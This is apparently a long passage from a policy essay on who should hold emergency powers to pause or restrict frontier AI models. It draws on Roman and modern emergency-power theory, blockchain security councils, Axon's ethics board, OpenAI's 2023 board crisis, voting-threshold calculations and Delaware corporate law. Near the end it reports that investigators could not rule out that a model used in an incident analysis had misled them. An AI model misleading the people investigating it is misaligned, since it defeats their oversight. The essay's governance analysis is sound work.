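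The proposal suits the following weeks much better. Once a model is offline or restricted, a body like the Board could ask whether the restriction is proportionate, how long it should last and what would end it. The Board asked these questions well in the Trump case. The government's order against Fable 5 had the same fault as Trump's suspension, and such a body could stop developers from repeating that fault in their own restrictions.

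### What makes a power real

The signatures on an Arbitrum emergency action change the software directly, so no one else has to carry it out. Meta's employees have to implement the Board's rulings. This has worked partly because anyone can check whether a post is still online. The public could also see whether a developer had withdrawn a model from general use, but not whether it had stopped using the model internally or kept a new filter switched on. An outside body would need its own access to verify either of these.

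A developer could build something closer to Arbitrum's system by programming its servers not to restore a suspended model without outside signatures. The outsiders could then keep the model offline, though they might not be able to suspend it themselves. The developer's engineers would have built this lock and might know how to remove it, so it would work best alongside a contract that prohibited its removal.

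Technical power of this kind should be as narrow as possible. Arbitrum's constitution restricts emergency actions to security emergencies, but whoever holds the keys can install any software. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, made a safer choice. The ENS DAO gave its security council the power to cancel malicious proposals with four of eight signatures. The ENS DAO explains that attackers who seized the keys could at worst block every decision, and only temporarily, because anyone can remove the council's power after two years. An AI body's keys should likewise allow it to suspend a model but not to change it or read users' conversations.

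Outside bodies can also misuse emergency powers, so it matters that they publish reports on how they use them. Many complaints about Arbitrum's April freeze concerned missing explanations, and the notice did not include a timeline of the council's decisions. The May notice had one, accurate to the minute. Arbitrum's rule requires a report only "at an appropriate time", which is sensible while attackers could still exploit a flaw, but lets the council decide how long to stay silent. An AI body would do better with a fixed deadline of perhaps two weeks, with a short extension for details that would help an attacker.

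## Who may legitimately invoke emergency powers?

At Arbitrum, the same nine council members decide that there is an emergency and act on it. Political theorists have long distrusted this arrangement, because people who gain power by declaring an emergency have a reason to declare one. Their arguments are about states facing war, revolt or terrorism, and only some apply to a company deciding whether to restrict a model.

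### The Roman dictator

Two consuls, serving one-year terms, normally governed the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that they appoint a dictator to take command. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) emphasizes the strict rule that the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. A consul therefore lost power by declaring an emergency, which gave him a strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for up to six months, could not start an offensive war and depended on the Senate for money. By Ackerman's count, about ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and none stayed past his term.

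Historians now doubt that the six-month limit on Roman dictators was as firm as once believed, and custom seems to have mattered more. Romans expected a dictator to finish a specific task and resign at once. That custom did not survive a century in which nobody held the office. Sulla and then Caesar revived the office to remake the state, and Caesar became dictator for life.

Ackerman admires the Roman rule but would not copy it, because a modern country chooses an experienced leader and it would be odd to replace that person in the middle of a crisis. A frontier developer has an even better reason to keep its own people in charge, since no outsider could take over running its servers at short notice. But it could still separate the two roles by letting an outside body declare the emergency and having the company's incident commander carry out the measures.

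### Standing powers and special laws

In 2004 the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguished two main types of emergency power. In one, the constitution lets somebody take special powers for a time, as Rome's did. In the other, the legislature passes an ordinary law that delegates special powers to the executive and then supervises how the executive uses them. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had come to rely mostly on ordinary laws.

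Under the second type, the courts and the legislature keep working as usual, and lawmakers can fit the powers to the crisis. But an emergency law looks like any other law and can easily stay in force after the crisis. A company faces a similar choice between adopting a charter beforehand and passing a board resolution during the incident. The resolution would suit the incident better, but the directors would be setting limits on their own company in a hurry, with management supplying most of the facts.

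### Making each extension harder

Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman expected more attacks and wanted governments to be able to act at once without making emergency rule permanent. Under his scheme, the executive can act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority of legislators can then extend the emergency for two or three months. A further two months requires 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

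South Africa already had a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but every later extension needs a 60% majority.

Under Ackerman's proposal, legislators must debate the emergency publicly every two months and renew it by rising majorities, so a smaller and smaller minority can end it. A president who will need the opposition's votes later has a reason to use the powers mildly, but also a reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents.

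A minority could end measures that the country still needs. Ackerman answers that most legislators will keep voting for an emergency if attacks continue. He prefers repeated votes to Poland's fixed limit of 90 days plus one 60-day extension, because a fixed limit can expire while the danger continues and tempt officials to break the law.

Strict approval rules may create the same temptation. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115 as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. This is only a correlation, and a country with more requirements also has more of them to break. Still, if a charter required two committees to approve an overnight shutdown, responders would probably bypass that rule in the first incident.

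### Can a charter define an emergency in advance?

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, thought rules like these could not cover every emergency, because a constitution can list only the ones its drafters imagined. When something else happens, somebody has to decide that the normal rules no longer apply. He argued that no rule can make that decision, and that whoever makes it has the final authority, whatever the constitution says. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922, in a line Ackerman quotes.

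This is a serious objection to any charter with a list of triggers. Few people writing such a list in 2025 would have included agents that turn a software store into a message board. A charter can allow for unforeseen events by leaving the definition of an emergency fairly open and specifying who decides, how long the decision lasts and who reviews it.

People who deal with surprises for a living rely heavily on rules. Stephen Holmes points out in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that emergency manuals are full of instructions written in advance, such as putting on your own oxygen mask before helping your children. He was replying to officials who treated respect for inherited legal rules as frivolous during the war on terror.

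The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet accept part of Schmitt's point, but suggest that officials might do better to break the law openly in a crisis and then ask the public for approval, so that courts do not stretch the law to excuse them. An engineer who shuts down a model without permission and explains afterwards would be doing something similar. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may keep doing it. For a company, the greater risk is probably inaction, because an engineer who could lose a job by acting will usually wait for permission.

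### The case for trusting the executive

In *Originalism and Emergencies*, a defense of their book *Terror in the Balance*, Vermeule and Posner (2007) argue that courts should defer to the executive and the legislature in an emergency. In their view, the executive has better information and can act faster. It will sometimes be wrong, but they see little reason to expect judges, who know less, to improve matters by intervening.

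A critical review from the Brennan Center lists three objections that the book tries to answer: governments panic, they put the burden on minorities, and each emergency leaves the executive with a little more power. The review calls the book's answers cogent but says that many readers will still feel uneasy. American history gives them some reason to, since the Supreme Court upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans in 1944 and Congress did not compensate them until 1988. Ackerman therefore agrees that judges cannot be relied on during a panic, but wants legislators to check the executive instead.

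Newer evidence also suggests that checks can work in a crisis. *The Bound Executive* (2021), by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, studied how countries governed during the first year of COVID-19. Legislatures supervised their governments and often passed new laws, and regional authorities pushed back against national ones. The paper argues that the older theories generalise from one kind of crisis, a threat to national security. An AI incident could resemble either a security threat or a pandemic. There is time for checks if a new jailbreak spreads over several weeks, but not if an agent is breaking into a hospital's computers.

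At a developer, the argument for deference favours the chief executive, who can get any information the company has and act without a vote. But the argument is weaker for a company than for a democracy. Voters can punish a president for an attack and also for a needless crackdown. A company bears nearly all the losses from a needless shutdown, but strangers may suffer most of the harm if it leaves a dangerous model running.

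### How a company differs from a state

Emergency powers usually let a government do more than normal, such as detaining people without the usual evidence, whereas an AI emergency would usually make a company do less. Political theorists worry that governments will declare too many emergencies and prolong them, but an AI developer is more likely to declare too few and end them too early.

This is a problem for Ackerman's rising majorities. When nobody can assemble the votes to extend an emergency, it lapses and citizens regain their liberties, but when a restriction on a model lapses, a possibly dangerous model returns to the public and its developer regains the revenue. A charter could instead let a full shutdown lapse into a milder restriction, which would stay until somebody showed that the developer had fixed the fault.

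People can also leave a company much more easily than a country. If the staff reject a decision, they can work elsewhere within days, so legal authority may not be enough to make the decision last.

Finally, a government can point to an election, whereas nobody elected a developer's directors or its outside advisers. A company can agree to let advisers restrict its own product, but the hospitals that use the product and the people it might harm have made no such agreement. These groups have more reason to accept a decision if they could read the rule beforehand, and if whoever invoked it must explain why and submit to a review.

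### Axon's drones

In 2022 the chief executive of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, used a national tragedy to bypass the company's advisers. *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022) reports that Axon had an AI Ethics Board of 13 outside experts. The board could only advise, but its members credited it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

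That spring the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew Axon could proceed anyway, so they also specified what controls a responsible trial would need.

Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) quotes him as saying, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality." Members of Axon's AI ethics board had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned on 6 June, and the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board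 Members* (Policing Project, 2022) says the announcement bypassed Axon's commitment to consult them.

Axon halted the project. Smith said it was unfortunate that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes the board's chair, Barry Friedman, asking, "What's the emergency?" Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis but pointed out that Axon could not have a product ready for a couple of years.

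This suggests testing any claim to emergency powers by asking what harm would occur in the time that normal procedure takes. Axon could have waited a month for its board without putting any child at greater risk. A developer could easily pass the test when withdrawing a model overnight, but usually not when skipping a safety review to release a model it says the world urgently needs.

The resignations probably helped stop the project, but advisers can resign only once. Axon lost most of its board and later bought a maker of military drones (The Markup, *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

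### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's board had much more power than Axon's advisers. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but could not make the decision last. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified about "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman rejects that description.

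Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for a new team at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Microsoft's chief executive guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted one, and Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of losing the staff ended the dispute. Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever, Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

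The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but had hurried, without a full inquiry or advance warning to important partners. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

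The directors and the staff also disagreed about what the company was for. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner replying that allowing this could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit's director can defend that position, but few people whose jobs and shares depended on the company were likely to accept it.

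The case is imperfect evidence about AI incidents, because WilmerHale found that product safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal. Pausing one model for two days would threaten employees far less than removing their chief executive. The pause would still need their cooperation, and the board would be wise to have its evidence ready and to tell the companies that host the model. This narrower power is also easier to use, because directors who can only dismiss the chief executive may reasonably hesitate to do so over a jailbreak.

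### Six possible invokers

The table compares the people who might declare an emergency at a frontier developer.

| Invoker | Knowledge | Interest | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can demand any information, but depends on staff to notice problems | Revenue, reputation and competition | Waits too long, or claims urgency to avoid a check |
| Incident commander | Sees logs and alerts first | Wants to restore service and avoid blame | Treats a new kind of danger as routine |
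| Board | Knows mostly what managers report | The company's fortunes, and its mission if it has one | Acts late, then too drastically |
| Outside body | Has experience from elsewhere, but little direct access | Its own reputation; pays little for a pause | Pauses too readily, or never hears of the incident |
| Employees | Know one system very well | Jobs and shares, but also conscience | Stay silent, or mistake a local oddity for a disaster |
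| Government | May have intelligence and warnings from other firms | Public safety, and politics | Imposes a broad order on thin evidence, or acts months late |

A board may know little about what its company is doing. Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT was released, testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. The government has the clearest legal authority and can bind every developer, but the Fable 5 order showed that it can cause major disruption when it acts without an agreed test for when to do so.

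The people best placed to notice an emergency mostly have something to lose by declaring one, so it makes sense to divide the power by time, as Ackerman does. The incident commander should be able to start a short pause alone, and an outside body should be able to start one if the company does not. People who do not profit from the model should then decide whether the pause continues. Employees need a way to report concerns directly to the outside body, but giving every employee the power to switch off a model that hospitals use would be reckless.

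### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause causes a loss of *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the pause prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

If a pause costs $20 million and would prevent a possible $2 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss exceeds 1%. If the pause would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%. The cost of the pause, *C*, should include the harm to customers as well as the developer's lost sales.

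The formula also shows why the choice of invoker matters even when everyone has the same evidence. If the developer would pay the full $20 million for the pause but only $200 million of the possible loss, because the victims could not recover the rest, its own threshold would be 10%. At a 4% chance of harm, leaving the model online would save the developer money on average but make society worse off. An official or adviser who pays nothing for a pause has the opposite bias and may want one at almost any level of risk.

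### How many votes?

A body has to turn its members' opinions into a decision. Suppose that it has five members, and that each recognises a real emergency 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three recognise a real emergency is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

The same calculation gives the other figures.

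| Votes needed | Real emergencies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring unanimity would miss two emergencies in three, even though every member is fairly good at the job. Letting any one member act would stop the model in about 40% of the cases where nothing was wrong. The sensible thresholds are in between, and the choice among them depends partly on how rare real emergencies are. If 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real, a two-vote rule catches nearly all of them but also causes about 81 needless pauses. A three-vote rule catches about nine and causes only eight or nine needless pauses.

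### When members share their information

These figures are too optimistic because members of a real body would not judge independently. They would probably all read the same briefing from the company. If they simply believed it, five votes would contain no more information than one, and every voting rule would give 80% detection and 10% false alarms.

In a less extreme case, suppose the briefing leaves out the crucial log in 15% of real emergencies, so that every member misses the danger. The body can then detect at most 85% of emergencies, whatever its size or voting rule, compared with the 99.3% shown in the table for two votes. A mistaken but alarming report could likewise convince all five members at once.

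In 2023, Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo about Altman for OpenAI's three independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that most or all of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. He fully believed what she told him and did not think to check it with the other people involved. The directors had their own dealings with Altman, so their votes to remove him did not rest on the memo alone. But the votes were less independent of one another than their number suggests. Murati later signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

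A body can recover some independence by having one member read the raw logs while another talks to the engineers and a third contacts possible victims. Members could also record a first opinion before discussing the case, so that the most confident speaker does not decide it for everyone.

### Why a short pause can need fewer votes

A short pause costs less than a long one, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose again that 1% of alerts are real and that the possible loss is $2 billion. If the five members judge independently, the chance of a real emergency is about 0.7% when exactly two vote yes, 20% when three do and 90% when four do.

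A two-day pause that costs $10 million has a threshold of 0.5%, so two votes are enough. With only two votes, the estimated probability of an emergency falls slightly, because three members saw nothing wrong, but it is still high enough to justify such a cheap pause. A month's pause that costs $150 million has a threshold of 7.5% and needs three votes. If it cost $500 million, the threshold would be 25% and the body would need four votes.

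Over 1,000 alerts, requiring two votes instead of three for the short pause would add about 72 needless pauses, costing roughly $720 million. It would also catch an average of 0.5 more emergencies, a benefit worth just over $1 billion. The net gain is modest, and it could disappear if frequent false alarms led staff to stop taking the body seriously.

The short pause also gives the members time to check the evidence, a benefit the formula leaves out. After two days they should know more, and if the danger is real, it is reasonable to expect a doubtful member to have been persuaded. But a developer would have a reason to withhold its logs if doing so could end the restriction. The charter should therefore stop the clock until the developer hands over the evidence the members asked for, so that withholding it would only prolong the restriction.

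## What would make such a body binding on a company and independent of it?

A charter can say that a restriction stays in place until the developer hands over its logs, but the developer could ignore that rule unless something obliged it to comply. The body's members might also be afraid to use the rule if the developer paid them and could replace them. Company law largely determines whether the body's decisions can bind the developer, while the body's independence depends more on who appoints, pays and informs its members.

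### Why a board can't simply hand over its judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the state's corporation law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the founding document a company files with the state. Lawyers often call it the company's charter, but it is separate from the charter of an emergency advisory body.

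Shareholders elect directors to use their own judgement, and can sue them for neglecting the company's interests. If directors signed away that judgement, shareholders would be electing people who no longer ran the company.

Directors may still take advice, and Section 141 protects those who rely in good faith on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A board that withdrew a model on an advisory body's recommendation would therefore have a good defence if shareholders sued over the lost revenue. But the board couldn't give outsiders its own powers by putting them on a board committee, because only directors can sit on one.

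Every contract restricts a board to some extent. For example, a developer that agrees to buy all its chips from one supplier can't buy them elsewhere. The leading recent case on when a contract restricts a board too much concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank.

### The Moelis case

In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. It required the board to get his written consent before making 18 kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, paying most dividends, adopting a budget and replacing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

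Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down most of the agreement in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). He first asked whether the contract was a commercial deal or an arrangement for governing the company. Supply contracts and loans are commercial, so section 141(a) does not invalidate them. A governance arrangement that substantially removes the directors' freedom to use their own judgement is unlawful unless it is in the certificate. The Moelis agreement had no commercial deal behind it, mostly bound the board rather than the company, and gave the board no way to end it. The company argued that its founder held only a veto. Laster replied that somebody who can block almost anything a board does is in effect directing the company.

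An agreement with an emergency advisory body would be easier to defend than the one Laster reviewed. He considered its 18 consent rights together and left open whether a smaller set would be lawful. A power to suspend one model for a few days would leave the board in charge of nearly everything else. However, that model might bring in most of the developer's revenue. A contract that lets outsiders suspend it also looks more like governance than like buying chips, so a court could decide either way.

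The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026 without ruling on whether the agreement broke section 141(a). Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the pension fund sued too late, nine years after the company disclosed the agreement, when the comparable legal deadline was three years. The delay would not have mattered if the agreement had been "void", meaning the company had no power to make it. The court found it only "voidable", because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate. In June the Court of Chancery examined the consequences of this distinction in a decision of more than 100 pages, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's deep doctrinal dive* (2026).

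A flawed agreement with an advisory body might therefore become safe from this kind of challenge after several years. Until then, a shareholder could still sue, and an expensive shutdown during that period would give shareholders a reason to do so.

### What Delaware now allows

Delaware changed the law in July 2024, five months after Laster's ruling. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a). The shareholder must give the company something in return, and the company can promise to take a particular action, to refrain from one, or to get the approval of certain "persons or bodies" before acting.

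The law doesn't cover an advisory body that owns no shares as a party to such a contract, but the body could still have a role in one, because the approving body doesn't have to be a shareholder. For example, a foundation could invest in a developer that promises to suspend a model within two hours if the advisory body calls for it, and not to restore the model without the body's approval. The promise to suspend is important because a right of approval alone might not apply to a model that is already online, as with OpenAI's safety committee.

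The foundation would normally enforce these promises, so the contract should give the advisory body the right to enforce them too. An ordinary investor would be a poor partner because it would lose money whenever the developer kept its promises.

If the developer instead contracted directly with a body that held no shares, it would rely on its older, general power to make contracts, and Section 122(18) would not protect the contract from a challenge like the one in Moelis. Giving the body a single share might not solve this, because the law requires the other party to sign in its capacity as a shareholder.

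One court has read that requirement fairly broadly. Potter Anderson's *Masimo Corp. v. Kiani* (2026) describes an April ruling on the employment contract of Joe Kiani, the former chief executive of the medical technology company Masimo. The court treated the contract as a shareholder agreement because Kiani had signed it at least partly as the person who controlled the company. A body that acquired one share only to sign such an agreement would have a weaker case.

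Section 122(18) has other limits. The contract can impose penalties only on the company, not on its directors, who keep their duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract if making or performing it would breach those duties. Directors who thought a suspension would ruin the company might break the contract and pay damages. Section 141(a) also still applies to anyone authorised to act as the company's agent. A promise by the developer to suspend the model would therefore be safer than appointing outsiders to suspend it in the developer's name.

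### Certificates, special shares and public law

A provision in the certificate of incorporation avoids much of this uncertainty, because section 141(a) expressly allows a certificate to give some of the board's powers to other people. Laster cites a 1966 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a provision letting a company's general counsel break deadlocks on the board.

The company could also issue a "golden share" for an independent trust to hold. This is a single preferred share whose special rights become part of the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect directors, but a golden share could in principle carry a direct right over emergency restrictions.

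Section 141(a) refers to the board's "powers and duties" together when a certificate gives them to other people. These outsiders might therefore owe duties to the company and its shareholders, even though they were appointed to free the decision from those interests. The certificate should specify what they may consider, as OpenAI's commitments do for its directors on safety and security.

The table compares the main routes. The speeds are rough estimates, since few of these routes have a record in AI emergencies.

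| Route | Who could enforce it | How fast | How the company could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate provision | Shareholders, and perhaps the body | Days at best, through a court | A board proposal and a shareholder vote |
| Contract with a shareholder | That shareholder, and the body if the contract allows it | Days at best, through a court | Renegotiate, or break it and pay damages |
| Contract with the body alone | The body | Days at best, with more risk of losing | Renegotiate, let it expire, or challenge its validity |
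| Golden share held by a trust | The trust | Days at best, through a court | Obtain the trust's consent, if the terms require it |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator, but usually not the body | Days to months | Persuade the regulator or its successor to release it |
| Licence condition | The licensing authority | Hours, if it can suspend the licence at once | Challenge the condition, or give up the licence and leave the market |
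| Statute | The government | Hours, if the law allows immediate orders | Persuade legislators to repeal it or a court to strike it down |

A developer could adopt any of the first four routes now. A licence condition would first need a law requiring frontier developers to have a licence, and the United States has no such law. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general show that undertakings to a regulator are practical, but an attorney general has to notice a breach and then decide to act.

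For a developer acting voluntarily, the golden share is probably the best choice, because the company and its ordinary shareholders could not cancel it on their own. It would be easiest to create before the company sells shares to the public, because there would be fewer owners to persuade and later buyers would know about the arrangement from the prospectus, as buyers of Moelis shares did.

No private route would work quickly against a company determined to resist. The trustees would have to ask a judge for an order while the model kept running. Their legal rights would mostly be useful as a threat to make the company comply without a lawsuit. A statute that allowed immediate orders and heavy penalties would be stronger, but it would normally give that power to officials rather than an advisory body.

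### Do emergency bylaws help?

Delaware also lets a board adopt special bylaws for emergencies, but these would be little help in most AI incidents. The Delaware Code's *§ 110. Emergency bylaws and other powers in emergency* (2024) covers attacks on the United States or on places where the company operates, nuclear disasters, epidemics and other catastrophes, and "similar" emergency conditions. An AI-driven attack on power grids might qualify, but a newly discovered jailbreak almost certainly would not.

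Section 110 mainly helps a company whose directors can't meet. The bylaws can let any officer call a board meeting and let whoever attends make decisions. The board can also approve a list of outsiders beforehand who would count as directors, but only as many as the meeting needs for a quorum. If enough real directors could join by telephone, the outsiders would have no vote. The bylaws stop operating when the emergency ends, and shareholders can repeal them, so they could not give outsiders a lasting say in whether a model returns to service.

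### Two bodies that disappeared

A company or government can also disable an outside body by removing its members. Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Google had chosen every member, and nothing obliged it to keep the council when those choices drew criticism.

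The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and private companies, to investigate major cyberattacks. In 2024 the board published a report that severely criticized the security failures at Microsoft that had let hackers linked to China read American officials' emails. The board was investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies in January 2025 when the department dismissed all its members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The department cited the misuse of resources rather than any fault in the board's work.

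Government appointment made the board independent enough to criticise Microsoft, but left it dependent on the department. An AI body would be harder to abolish if several institutions appointed its members. The developer might choose one, a regulator two and a scientific academy two. The fixed terms and job security that Yoshino and Lemos propose would also help. The terms should be fairly short, perhaps three years, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly and a long term would protect members who hadn't kept up.

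### Who chooses and pays the experts?

Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep AI companies friendly. CalMatters reports that, to address this, the governor's panel later proposed that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies.

If the state assigned auditors to companies, the auditors would be less afraid of losing their next contract. They would still need the company's engineers to help them find the right logs, and an engineer can be unhelpful without breaking any rule. The state's choices might also become political. California is suing OpenAI, so the company could reasonably ask whether officials would choose its auditor fairly.

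The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Earlier versions would have created a new state commission for this work. Under an even earlier draft, courts would have presumed that developers had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified their model. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. Its omission is probably an improvement, because the presumption would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

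The register of auditors under AB 1405 will come with independence standards, according to CIO Dive. Neither law's published summary mentions the state assigning auditors.

In the EU, public officials choose the experts. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the EU appointed 60 people to its scientific panel in June, with no more than three from any one country. A third of the members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer. An emergency body could use a similar rule to let a minority obtain evidence, but require more votes to restrict a model, because sharing a log harms a developer far less than losing a product for a week.

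The body also needs funding that the company can't use to influence its decisions. A developer could pay a fixed sum into an independent fund, which would pay members the same amount whether or not they restricted anything. The sum should cover several years, since a company that pays annually can cut the budget after a decision it dislikes. Members should also disclose their investments and past employment, and stand aside from cases involving a company in which they have an interest.

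Investigators may also depend on a company for their tools. METR and Redwood Research used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, to help read the agents' messages in the Hugging Face case. The Next Web reports that the two groups could not rule out that the model had misled them. Using a competitor's model would avoid this problem but create another conflict of interest, and OpenAI might refuse to send confidential logs to a competitor.

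Publicly owned computers running openly available models would be more neutral, though probably less capable. California's panel proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud service. Auditors might be able to use it for such work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside body also depends on employees willing to talk to it. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

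Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

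Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and said she could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards. Her account does not involve METR.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

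The two sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders played some part, at least for Korbak and Balesni. They disagree about whether the contact broke legitimate rules or gave OpenAI a pretext for removing critics. OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle this. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is very sceptical of the company but accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private.

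The dismissals could discourage other employees, whichever account is right. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

An emergency body would need rules on employees' contact with it before an incident, because an engineer who gets a call from one of its members should know whether they could be fired for answering. The charter could authorise any employee to give the body relevant information through a secure channel. The company could still punish someone who sent the same files to a competitor. The company could also agree to show its evidence to an independent arbitrator before dismissing an employee who had recently helped the body.

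Whistleblower laws offer some further protection. California's panel wants to extend the state's existing protections to contractors and former employees. But a law designed for people who report wrongdoing may not protect an engineer who answers an outsider's technical questions.

### Confidential evidence and lawsuits

A body that makes binding decisions would need a contractual right to see logs, internal test results and the model itself. Its members would have to accept strict confidentiality, because a disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help attackers use a flaw the developer had not yet fixed. The company should be able to ask for redactions on these grounds, but someone else should settle disputes about them, because the company could otherwise hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk.

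Members would also need protection from lawsuits. A hospital might sue after losing access to a model it relied on, or shareholders might sue over lost revenue. Delaware's emergency bylaw provision protects officers, directors and employees from liability except for wilful misconduct, but does not mention outside advisers. A private advisory body also could not assume that the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs would cover it.

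The developer could promise to pay its advisers' legal costs and buy insurance for them. It should not be able to withdraw this promise for decisions already made, since an adviser who feared losing the protection might hesitate to restrict a model. The promise should not cover bribery or deliberate leaks.

### Close to the company or far from it?

Evaluators who work inside a developer get to know its systems, but they may also make friends there, hope for a job or worry about losing access. Evaluators who work outside it avoid most of these pressures but may have to rely on the company's briefings.

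CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the governor asked experts to study placing independent monitors in AI labs for regular audits. An emergency body could use such monitors, who would work inside the company but have an outside employer, to gather facts, and leave the decision to members with no daily contact with the company. But if the monitors had become too sympathetic to the company, the members would receive a biased account and might not realise it.

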